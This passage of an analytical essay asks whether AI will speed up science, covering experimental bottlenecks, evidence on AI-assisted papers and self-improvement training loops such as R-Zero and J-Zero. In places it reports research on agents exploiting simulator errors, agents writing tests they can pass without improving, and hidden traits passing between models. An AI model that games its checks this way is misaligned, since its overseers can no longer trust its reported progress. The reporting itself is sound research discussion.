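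**Institutional choice** covers decisions that evidence alone can't settle, such as which research matters most and how much risk is acceptable. Agents can analyse the options, but DeBardeleben argues that a person or institution has to take responsibility for the decision.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will matter more for AI's effects on society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They complain that people often end the discussion there, when they should go on to ask whether trials could be faster, what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer and how regulators might change. Some slow steps exist because people chose them,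 such as rules about trials, and governments can change those even though they can't shorten the time a disease takes to develop.

### What better reasoning can save

DeBardeleben argues that some tasks depend on things no amount of reasoning can supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority of an institution. He is answering the obvious objection that selection and validation both involve reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. His answer seems right, but it leaves open how many measurements a discovery needs.

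Amodei hopes biology will move ten times as fast, which would mean finishing the ten-year project in one year. With reasoning cut to two weeks, the experiments would have to shrink from six years to 0.96 years, a cut of 84%. Better reasoning could help shorten them in several ways.

AI could avoid experiments that fail. Suppose one candidate in ten works and a team tests them one at a time. The team needs ten tests on average to find a success. If better selection raises the odds to one in two, it needs only two, or 80% fewer. If all six years went on tests like these, the project would now take about 1.24 years and go eight times as fast. But even perfect selection would require one test, to confirm that the choice was right.

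There is some evidence that AI can choose well what to test. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two drugs and Google's Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging, but five drugs is a very small sample. If Peltz and Co-Scientist were equally good at choosing, there would still be a 30% chance that the two drugs that worked were both among Co-Scientist's three. Tests on cells are also only an early step toward showing that a drug works in patients.

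Simulations could also replace some experiments. Bisht and colleagues note that a standard calculation of whether a material is stable takes hours, while trying to make the material can take months. The calculation saves a lot of time when it is reliable, but it is only an approximate guide to stability. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to filter out bad candidates and real experiments to test the rest. They also warn that agents are good at exploiting errors in a simulator, finding designs that score well in it but fail in reality. More powerful reasoning could make this worse unless the simulator also improves, which requires measurements.

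Old data has a similar limitation. In health records, for example, patients on one drug may do better than others because doctors gave that drug to healthier patients. Finding out whether the drug itself helped requires an experiment or extra assumptions about how doctors chose who got it. Data on existing treatments is an even weaker guide to an untried one.

Agents can make the analytical parts of validation easier by rerunning code, looking for errors and suggesting other explanations for a result. A system with a broader knowledge of yeast might have spotted the alternative explanation for Adam's glutaminase result, but telling the two explanations apart could still have required another experiment. In mathematics, by contrast, a formal proof can settle a question without an experiment, because a computer can check it.

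The largest savings may come from inventing better ways to do experiments. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so biologists now routinely make measurements that were once impractical. In the elasticity model, this kind of progress raises *E*. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited reasoning, output is twice *E*, so ten times as much experimental capacity means ten times as much output. The ceiling on scientific output can therefore rise over time. But someone first has to build and test the new instruments, and laboratories have to buy them and learn to use them.

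Some studies are slow because of what they measure. To find out directly whether a treatment prevents a disease from returning for five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years. An earlier sign, such as a blood test result, could give a quicker answer if it reliably predicts what happens later, but researchers need patients they have already followed for long enough to establish that it does. Better reasoning can reduce the number of such studies and help people learn more from each one, but it can't provide a study's result before the event it measures has happened.

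### Slow steps in AI research

AI research avoids many of these limits, but it still has slow steps, such as large training runs that need scarce computing power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how growth depends on the "generation time", the time each round of self-improvement takes. Capabilities can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If designing, training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, the infinite run of doublings in the earlier example with λ at 1.2 can't happen. Such a minimum rules out only the most extreme kind of explosion, since growth could still be faster than exponential.

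The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical even of milder versions. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a gap of only about a factor of two. This difference shows how much the estimates depend on the model and data behind them. Naam also cited a lack of visible acceleration in September 2026, but METR's November report of faster progress at Anthropic weakens that argument. He says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

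Selection and validation may also be slow steps in AI research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that recent gains have been largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer automatically. He describes an experiment in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers, but not the papers, and the human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed. Kapoor and colleagues, who plan to repeat such tests with newer models, say the reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. The agents still wrote complete papers, and experts had to spend time reading them to find out that they weren't good enough.

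## The view that output grows faster than knowledge

Some people worry that AI may multiply papers and funding proposals without adding much to what scientists know, and that the extra volume may even slow some fields down. Agents that write complete papers of little value are a small example. People who hold this view accept that AI makes individual scientists more productive but doubt that science as a whole gains much from it.

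### Why more papers could mean slower progress

*Could AI slow science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, July 2025) describes a "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but measures of progress have stayed flat or fallen. When researchers compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, they rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite huge growth in funding and staff. The share of Nobel-winning discoveries that had appeared in the previous 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015, although prize committees may have become slower to recognise important work.

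Narayanan and Kapoor admit that all these measures have flaws. One popular index, which uses citations to measure how "disruptive" a paper is, gives a low score to AlphaFold, the protein-structure system behind a 2024 Nobel Prize. They are confident that science now makes less progress per researcher and per dollar, but less sure that overall progress has slowed.

This trend predates AI, but AI could make it worse because scientists can only read so much. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 50 of them important, and each scientist reads 100 at random. Each will read five important papers on average. If AI doubles the output to 2,000 papers, 60 of them important, the field produces 20% more important work, but each scientist reads only three important papers. In practice, scientists don't choose at random. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Chu and Evans, who found that when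 a field publishes a very large number of papers, scientists turn to work that is already well known, and new ideas struggle to catch on. AI could also help scientists find important papers. In the example, a tool that doubled their chances of picking one would raise the number they read from three to six.

AI can also spread errors. Kapoor and Narayanan collected flaws in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. Some of these papers included the test data in the training data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. Their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators, compares this to teaching to the test. It also cites a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. In these cases, people misused older kinds of AI. Today's agents may make fewer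 such mistakes per paper, but they can write many more papers.

Even accurate predictions can hold science back if they lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept adding small circles, called epicycles, to make their predictions fit what they observed. The predictions were about as good as those of the rival theory, so accuracy alone couldn't show which theory was right. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will produce the equivalent of epicycles in many fields. In one experiment they cite, a model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits extremely well without learning the law of gravity. Missing the underlying law matters less in work such as weather forecasting, where the prediction is the goal.

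### What happens to scientists' output

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts, and its labels mostly matched those of human experts. It labelled about 311,000 papers (0.75%) as AI-assisted. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

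Part of this gap would exist even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues sort scientists by whether they have ever published an AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If AI papers were scattered at random, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 53% for a scientist with 100. The gap persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish cause and effect. The estimate also seems to depend heavily on the method. In an earlier version of the study, which Kapoor and Narayanan told the senators about, AI users published only 67% more papers.

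Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tracked individual authors' output across 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and measured how its word choices differed from the originals. Authors' output rose after their first abstract with signs of AI, compared with similar authors who had none. The increase was 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science and law). The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because AI saves the most time for people writing in a second language.

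This design is better than a simple comparison of users and non-users, but it has its own selection problem. An author can show up as an AI user only by posting a paper, so the apparent date of adoption will often fall at the start of a productive period. The method also misses people who heavily edit what the AI writes.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex prose were more likely to get through peer review, while among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Polished writing used to be weak evidence of careful work, but AI seems to have made it useless as a signal.

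Something similar may be happening with funding. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examines proposals from two large American universities. Those with a high level of AI-assisted text were about four percentage points more likely to win money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) than those with a low level, even when the same investigators wrote both. The study found no significant link at the National Science Foundation. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, cite evidence that AI-assisted NIH proposals also tend to differ less from earlier research. AI may steer people towards safe projects that reviewers like, or it may just help them explain ordinary projects more clearly.

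A randomised experiment avoids the selection problem. In 2024, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*) emailed authors AI-written feedback on about half of 31,020 preprints. Over the next month these authors posted 12.55% more revisions than the others, though a revision isn't necessarily an improvement. The increase amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers, because few preprints are revised in any given month. Many authors probably never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback may have been larger.

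Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for effects on science as a whole by comparing arXiv papers from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, without trying to detect AI use. The number of papers in the AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but growth elsewhere had sped up only slightly. Authors who had posted before 2020 were putting their names on more papers each year. But their output was flat when Brand split the credit for each paper among its authors, so the increase came from larger teams. If the AI users studied by Kusumegi and colleagues also joined larger teams, some of their gains might disappear when credit is split this way.

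Brand also found that the number of theorems per paper had barely changed. GPT-5.4 agents reviewed 4,800 proofs and found that errors had, if anything, become more common in 2025. These included simple algebra mistakes that a model could have caught, which suggests that many authors weren't using AI to check their proofs. However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes after 2022, and it excludes unfinished research and research that companies keep private.

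Brand's charts stop at 2025, and submissions have since surged. arXiv's own figures, given in Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), show 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools. On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, but it still received a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

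Avasthi (2026) objects in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* that the cap treats faster science as a problem. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and may have more than two real findings to report. We can't tell from submission counts alone how much of the increase comes from such work.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

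Hao and colleagues also found that AI-assisted research covers a narrower range of topics. They used a language model to place each paper as a point in space, with similar papers close together, and measured how widely batches of papers spread out. AI-assisted papers spread 4.63% less widely than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data, where they solve known problems and raise few new ones.

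This finding comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, might well cluster more than papers in general. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed a whole field, although they could if most scientists started using AI.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, used the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure how varied whole fields were over time. They calculated how much random pairs of papers differed in their words and technical terms. Physics and mathematics stayed as varied after 2022 as before. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, as researchers converged on subjects such as deep learning, but this trend slowed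 slightly in later years. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but most of this change disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases from sections on matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

That is good evidence against a dramatic narrowing but weaker evidence against a mild one. Two random papers have so little in common that some extra crowding around popular topics might not show up.

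Other results suggest that AI can broaden research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers cited more books, newer papers and slightly less famous work after they began using AI. Ding, Lawson and Shapira studied more than a million papers from 2004 to 2024 and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. They defined creativity as novelty combined with citations, so the popularity of AI as a subject may have raised the scores. Papers that applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem were more likely to introduce new terms.

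*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. AI used in the research method can help scientists search more widely, while a language model that thousands of people use to frame and write their papers can make familiar ideas easier to repeat. The second use is the more worrying of the two if scientists also start getting their hypotheses from the same few models. Bisht and colleagues' experiment suggests that using a wider range of models would add little variety. Papers published up to 2025 show little sign that the range of ideas is narrowing, but few scientists relied on models for their hypotheses then.

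### Can models question what they have learned?

Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face doubts that models will have the most important ideas. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), he replied to Amodei's prediction of a century's progress in a decade. Wolf had been an excellent student but was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher, good at answering questions but bad at doubting what he had learned. He thinks models have the same weakness because developers train and test them on questions with known answers. This produces what he calls "yes-men on servers", whereas Copernicus had to reject what nearly every expert believed.

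Wolf and Amodei draw opposite lessons from CRISPR. Amodei sees the long delay before anyone used it for general gene editing as a sign that more intelligence would have helped. Wolf thinks somebody had to look at a familiar fact in an unfamiliar way, which is a different skill. We can't tell from the history who is right, since a system that knew all of biology might have made the connection without being rebellious. But Wolf has identified a real difficulty for training, because a developer can reward a correct answer within seconds, while it may take decades to learn that a question was a good one.

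Wolf also wrote that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts and were mostly filling gaps between things people already knew. That description is no longer fair, because AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Every proof combines steps that mathematicians accept, so recombining is hardly a limitation if it settles a question that nobody else could settle.

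Elegant proofs by models don't refute Wolf's larger claim, because he expected them and said in advance that they wouldn't count. For him, the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be inventing the game of Go rather than playing it brilliantly. In mathematics, it might be connecting two fields and opening up a new one. By Wolf's own count, science produces only one or two such breakthroughs a year, so nearly all human scientists fail to meet this standard too. He suggests testing models on a recent discovery they have never encountered, to see whether they start asking the right questions, but it is hard to find a discovery that their training data doesn't already reveal.

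Narayanan and Kapoor have a different concern about proofs, which is that AI could leave mathematics with more solved problems and fewer people who understand the solutions. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that others left the field. Many interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow and mathematicians get credit mainly for proving things. Few people now understand the subject as well as specialists did then. AI could have the same effect on many areas of mathematics at once. In materials science, by contrast, a recipe that works is valuable even if nobody knows why it works.

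### How much of the argument holds up

The number of papers published is a poor measure of scientific progress because it can overstate or understate it. One researcher can split a minor finding into three papers, while a company may use AI to make an important advance and publish nothing. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes at least five ways to measure research productivity and notes that they don't rise and fall together.

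Much of the evidence is also old by the standards of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues' data ends in June 2024, before models trained to reason at length became available, and most of Hao and colleagues' data predates ChatGPT. One reader complained that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay was about models like those of July 2025, while the predictions it disputed were about very different future systems.

More capable models would weaken parts of the argument, because they should make fewer mistakes and could help correct other people's. But they would also write papers faster, and scientists would still have limited time to read and understand them. The claim that output can grow faster than knowledge is therefore the strongest part of the view. It fits the evidence up to 2025, when AI users were producing more papers but Brand found no increase in theorems per paper and no drop in errors. Nobody has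 yet measured how much the surge in submissions since then has added to knowledge.

The claim that AI is already slowing science is much weaker. The mechanisms are plausible and some of the errors are well documented, but none of these studies shows a field making less progress because of AI. The danger is probably greatest where mistakes can go unnoticed in data or code for years. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, though a checked proof may still go unread.

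## Can models improve each other without an outside check?

A proof checker can supply reliable rewards in mathematics, but most subjects have no equivalent. If models could grade one another reliably enough, they could practise on any subject without waiting for people or experiments. Several research groups have built training loops to try this. The loops raise test scores, but most stall after a few rounds, which counts against the view that gains will compound.

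### How R-Zero trains two copies of a model

The system in *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model. One copy, the Challenger, writes maths problems, and the other, the Solver, answers them. Nobody supplies any problems or answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes problems and the Solver answers each one ten times. Training rewards the Challenger for problems that split the Solver's answers.
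2. The Challenger writes 8,000 new problems. The Solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, which the system treats as correct.
3. The system keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The Solver trains on the remaining problems, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

Let *p* be the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward is

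*r* = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|.

Suppose the Solver answers "12" five times, "15" three times, and gives two other answers once each. Then *p* is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the maximum. If nine answers match, the reward is 0.2, and if all ten match, it is zero. The system also penalizes repetition, so if a quarter of the problems in the batch are near-copies of this one, the reward drops by 0.25.

The formula favours problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, because a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never gets right. But *p* measures only how much the answers agree. The Solver's answers may differ because a problem is hard, is ambiguous or has no answer, and the Challenger earns the same reward in each case.

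### When the majority is wrong

The label here is 12. Suppose the Solver's answers divide in the same way during training. The average reward is 0.5, so each answer of 12 has an advantage of 0.5 and every other answer −0.5. If the right answer is actually 15, training pushes the Solver away from its three correct answers and towards its five answers of 12. Afterwards it might answer 12 eight times out of ten. Its answers would be more consistent but less often right, and nothing inside the loop would show that 12 is wrong.

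Voting still helps if the majority is right more often than a single answer. On problems with only two possible answers, the majority of nine attempts is right 73% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already gives more often. If that answer is right on most problems, training on the majority can raise the model's average score while making it worse on the rest.

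### What R-Zero gained

These results are for a model with four billion weights (4B). Huang and colleagues used two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to estimate how many of the labels were right.

| Round | Average maths score | Labels right, by GPT-4o's answers | Labels right, by Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
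| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

More than four-fifths of the improvement came in the first round, and the score fell in the fourth. The two checkers give different counts of correct labels, but both counts fall steeply. As the problems get harder, the majority is wrong more often. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for such systems.

Using two separate copies of a model helps. When Huang and colleagues had a single model play both parts, its score fell after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were right.

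Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline, though. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion weights, started to get worse when 71% of its labels were still right, while the model with 4 billion weights kept improving with only 49% right. A model may be able to learn from labels that are wrong half the time because training mostly brings out skills it acquired in pre-training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which even spurious rewards improved the maths scores of certain models. R-Zero's gains also depended on the base model, at about five to seven points for two Qwen models but only two to three for two models based on Llama.

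Most of the improvement came without training the Challenger. An 8B model improved from 48.6 to 52.1 with an untrained Challenger, and to 53.7 when the Challenger was trained as well.

Other researchers have had mixed results with R-Zero. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran a version of it for five rounds. Their 4B model gained about eight points, but their 8B model gained only half a point. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, found a gain of nearly six points for the same 8B model. The two groups used different tests and labels. Dineen and colleagues also reported the score after the last round, while Chu and colleagues used the best round before the scores fell. Finding the best round takes a benchmark with known answers, which is an outside check, so researchers without one wouldn't know when to stop the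 loop.

### Why a loop can gain anything, and when it stops

A loop can improve a model only if its grader recognises right answers more reliably than the model produces them. This is often possible because checking can be much easier than solving. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The grader in R-Zero gets its advantage from comparing ten answers instead of relying on one.

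Such an advantage can run out. Suppose a solver gets 20% of its answers right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 18 right ones and 16 wrong ones. If the solver learns to produce only the kinds of answers the judge accepts, its accuracy rises from 20% to 53%. But if the judge keeps making the same mistakes, it now accepts every answer, so its scores can't help the solver improve further, even though 47% of the answers are wrong.

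With a judge that never accepted a wrong answer, the solver could keep improving on any problem it sometimes got right. Similarly, voting can't correct the solver once it gives the same answer every time, because ten identical answers contain no more information than one. The solver can still improve if practice on one problem helps with others.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes this kind of false progress in agents that write their own tests. The agents could improve their test results without getting better at the real task. Weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies while keeping tests that were easy to pass.

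*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a system had to work out a hidden rule, with or without outside evidence. When it trained on its own conclusions, it barely improved on outside tests, even though those conclusions always fitted the evidence it had accepted. With randomly chosen outside checks, it reached 99% accuracy and recovered the exact rule in 87.5% of runs. It learned faster still when it could choose what to check. The task was much simpler than most scientific problems, but the experiment shows that a system can learn almost nothing even when its conclusions are perfectly consistent.

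Even one outside check may help. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change between rounds gradually fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step in the third round made the answers change more again. But an answer can change without improving, so this result doesn't show that the check made the answers better.

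### Keeping the problems varied

R-Zero can also stall because the Challenger runs out of new kinds of problem. Any template that reliably makes the Solver's answers disagree earns a high reward, so training makes the Challenger use it more. The Challenger can earn this reward by writing confusing problems. Dineen and colleagues contrast this with games such as Go, where the rules decide who has won and a player can stay hard to beat only by playing well.

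Most of the narrowing in their experiment happened between the first and second rounds. For the 8B model, the average share of the Solver's answers that agreed rose from 71% to 92%, so most of the problems were too easy to be useful. By the last round, only 510 of about 8,000 problems were in the useful range, and 163 of those came with the right answer, according to GPT-4.1-mini, another outside model. Standard measures of repetition, which compare the wording of problems, did not detect the change.

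Dineen and colleagues tried a simple remedy called vocabulary dropout. For each batch of problems, it blocks a random quarter of the words and word fragments the Challenger can use, apart from a few needed for formatting. Because the blocked set keeps changing, the Challenger can't rely on the same phrases. After five rounds, the 8B model's average score was 43.8, compared with 39.4 for ordinary R-Zero. Some of this 4.4-point gain comes from very small tests. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem American competition, the 7.8-point gain is just over two problems. But the score also rose 4.6 points on OlympiadBench, a much larger test. For the 4B model, blocking a quarter of the vocabulary lowered the average by 1.8 points, while blocking 15% raised it by 1.0.

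More variety did not make the answers more reliable. With vocabulary dropout, the number of problems in the useful range rose from 510 to 1,408, and the number of those with right answers rose from 163 to 325. But the share with right answers fell from 32% to 23%.

The problems themselves can still be good training material. Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini solve problems from the last round and kept those where its answer matched the original one, between a fifth and a third of the total. They then trained a fresh 4B model on these problems. Its score rose from 30.1 to 38.2 with problems from ordinary R-Zero, and to 41.3 with problems from vocabulary dropout. So even the narrow set of problems from ordinary R-Zero was useful once a stronger model had removed the bad ones.

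### Training the judge as well

Open-ended tasks such as writing have no single right answer to vote on, so a judge model has to supply the reward. A fixed judge has the limit described above, because the solver eventually learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues train the judge alongside the Challenger and the Solver.

Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it, since training the judge on its own scores would only reinforce its mistakes. Some pairs contain the Solver's and the Challenger's answers to a problem the Challenger wrote. The Solver's answer should be better because only the Solver has trained to answer well. Other pairs contain an answer built up from smaller subtasks and one the Solver wrote in a single attempt, and the built-up answer should be better.

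These assumptions were not always right. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers independently. The Solver's answer beat the Challenger's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. The built-up answer won only 21% of the time in the first round and didn't win more than half until the fourth, so in the first three rounds most pairs of that type trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. The built-up answer later won 70% to 80% of the time.

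J-Zero still did better than R-Zero. Over ten rounds, it raised a 4B model's score from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. R-Zero peaked after two rounds at 49.6 and 12.7. When Chu and colleagues kept J-Zero's judge fixed, scores levelled off after about three rounds at 52.7 and 16.4. So J-Zero got most of its gain on checkable tasks even with a fixed judge, while updating the judge mattered more on open-ended tasks.

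This is the best evidence that a loop can keep improving for longer without an outside check at each round. But J-Zero's judge started as a published reward model, which already contained information about which answers people prefer. The open-ended benchmarks also use language models as judges, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that other models rate highly.

### Putting an outside check inside the loop

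Other systems keep the self-play but judge answers by something other than a model's opinion. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets and solves programming tasks, and the system checks the work by running the code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a problem-setter and a solver using an external search tool.

In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model learns to set up optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. The system, OPT-Zero, first has the model write a problem in words, with matching equations and code. Conventional optimisation software solves the equations to find the best possible value. The model then sees only the words and has to reconstruct the equations and code. It earns the highest reward if its results match the value the software found.

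After 15 rounds, OPT-Zero's model with 8 billion weights averaged 81.6% across six benchmarks. The best system trained on curated examples averaged 83.9%, and GLM-5, a general model with 744 billion weights, averaged 81.5%. On complex linear problems, OPT-Zero scored 58.6%, much worse than the 77.5% for the best system trained on curated examples. Training the model to set better problems clearly helped here, since the average was 75.1% without it.

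The optimisation software provides only a partial check, because it doesn't test whether the words and equations describe the same problem. If the text specifies at least 40 lorries but the equations specify at most 40, the software will solve the equations correctly, but they won't match the problem in the text. Jiang and colleagues discard problems that the model never solves, which should remove many of these mismatches. This filter won't catch cases where the model makes the same mistake when writing a problem and when reading it.

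An outside check also doesn't guarantee better training. In Huang and colleagues' tests, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on maths by 3.5 points with a 4B model and by 1.0 with an 8B model. R-Zero had practised on maths and Absolute Zero on code, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the checks. But they suggest that over a short run, relevant practice with some wrong labels can improve a model more than reliably labelled practice on a less relevant subject.

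The check doesn't have to cover every answer either. In *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a generator reads textbook passages and writes questions with answers, some of which may be wrong. Its reward depends on how much each question would help the solver with a small set of real science questions that have verified answers. The system estimates this by comparing the direction in which training on the new question would move the solver's weights with the direction that would improve its results on the verified set. A confusing question might lead the solver to give conflicting answers, but it should earn little reward unless it also teaches something useful.

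This method raised an 8B model's scores on several hard benchmarks by more than 20% relative to its scores before training. An 8B generator that kept learning was also more useful for maths and coding than a fixed generator four times its size. Chen and colleagues therefore show that a small amount of verified data can guide training on a much larger amount of unverified data, although the quality of the questions in the verified set limits the quality of that guidance.

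### Sharing experience between different models

Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so different models may have more to teach each other. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small Qwen models, one of which specialised in maths. Both models trained on the same problems with known answers and shared their experience in three ways.

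| What the models share | How each model uses it | Result compared with training alone |
|---|---|---|
| All their answers | Trains on both models' attempts | Lower average accuracy, with the weaker model struggling most |
| Only their scores | Trains on its own attempts, but grades them partly against both models' scores | As good or better for most of the training |
| Verified right answers | Imitates the other model's right answer when all its own attempts have failed | Best overall, with faster early progress |

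Sharing right answers works well because it gives a model something to learn from when all its own attempts fail, a case where ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it nothing. A model that has already found a right answer keeps practising in its own way. Sharing only scores can't help a model whose attempts have all failed, because it may learn that the other model succeeded but not how. Sharing every answer pulls the weaker model towards solutions it would rarely produce itself.

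Liu and colleagues ran each version of this comparison only once, so small differences between them may be noise. They did test the sharing of right answers with models from four families. But the method depends on knowing which answers are right. If the models had to rely on confidence or agreement instead, they could pass on their mistakes just as efficiently.

### Model collapse and hidden traits

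Huang and colleagues suspect that R-Zero's late decline is partly a form of model collapse, in which a model that trains on its own output loses variety and exaggerates its own biases. In the best-known demonstration, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before. Unusual content disappeared first, and the later models produced repetitive nonsense. If a model uses an expression in one of every 1,000 sentences on average, and the next model trains on 1,000 of its sentences, there is a 37% chance that the expression is missing from the next model's training data.

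Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this happens when each new dataset replaces the last. When they kept the original human data and added the synthetic data to it, their models did not collapse. In a simple statistical model of the process, they found that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting level if the data accumulates.

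Model collapse is therefore a reason to keep real data, but it doesn't rule out training on synthetic data. It may affect R-Zero somewhat differently, since R-Zero rewards answers that match the majority's instead of copying text. But R-Zero has no set of real problems to draw on. OPT-Zero kept a store of its earlier problems, and its average fell from 81.6% to 72.9% without it.

A model can also pick up traits that nobody intended to teach it. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. A student model trained on these lists chose owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. In such pairs, training the student to imitate one kind of output can make it more like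 the teacher in other ways too.

Checking that the answers are right would not remove a hidden trait. The risk of passing one on is clearest in distillation, where a student imitates its teacher. It is probably smaller in R-Zero, where the Solver learns from its own attempts. Using models from different families, as Liu and colleagues did in some of their tests, should also reduce it.

### Limits in theory and the cost of checking

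*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no checking program can accept every real improvement and nothing else. A counterexample is a proposed new version of an agent that contains a copy of the checking program. It works badly if the program would accept it and well if the program would reject it, so either decision is wrong. This is a worst case, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an agent by accident. The proof also allows for reliable checking when the number of proposals is limited and each test must finish within a set time. But accepted changes are then improvements only according to the test, so bad changes will still pass a bad test.

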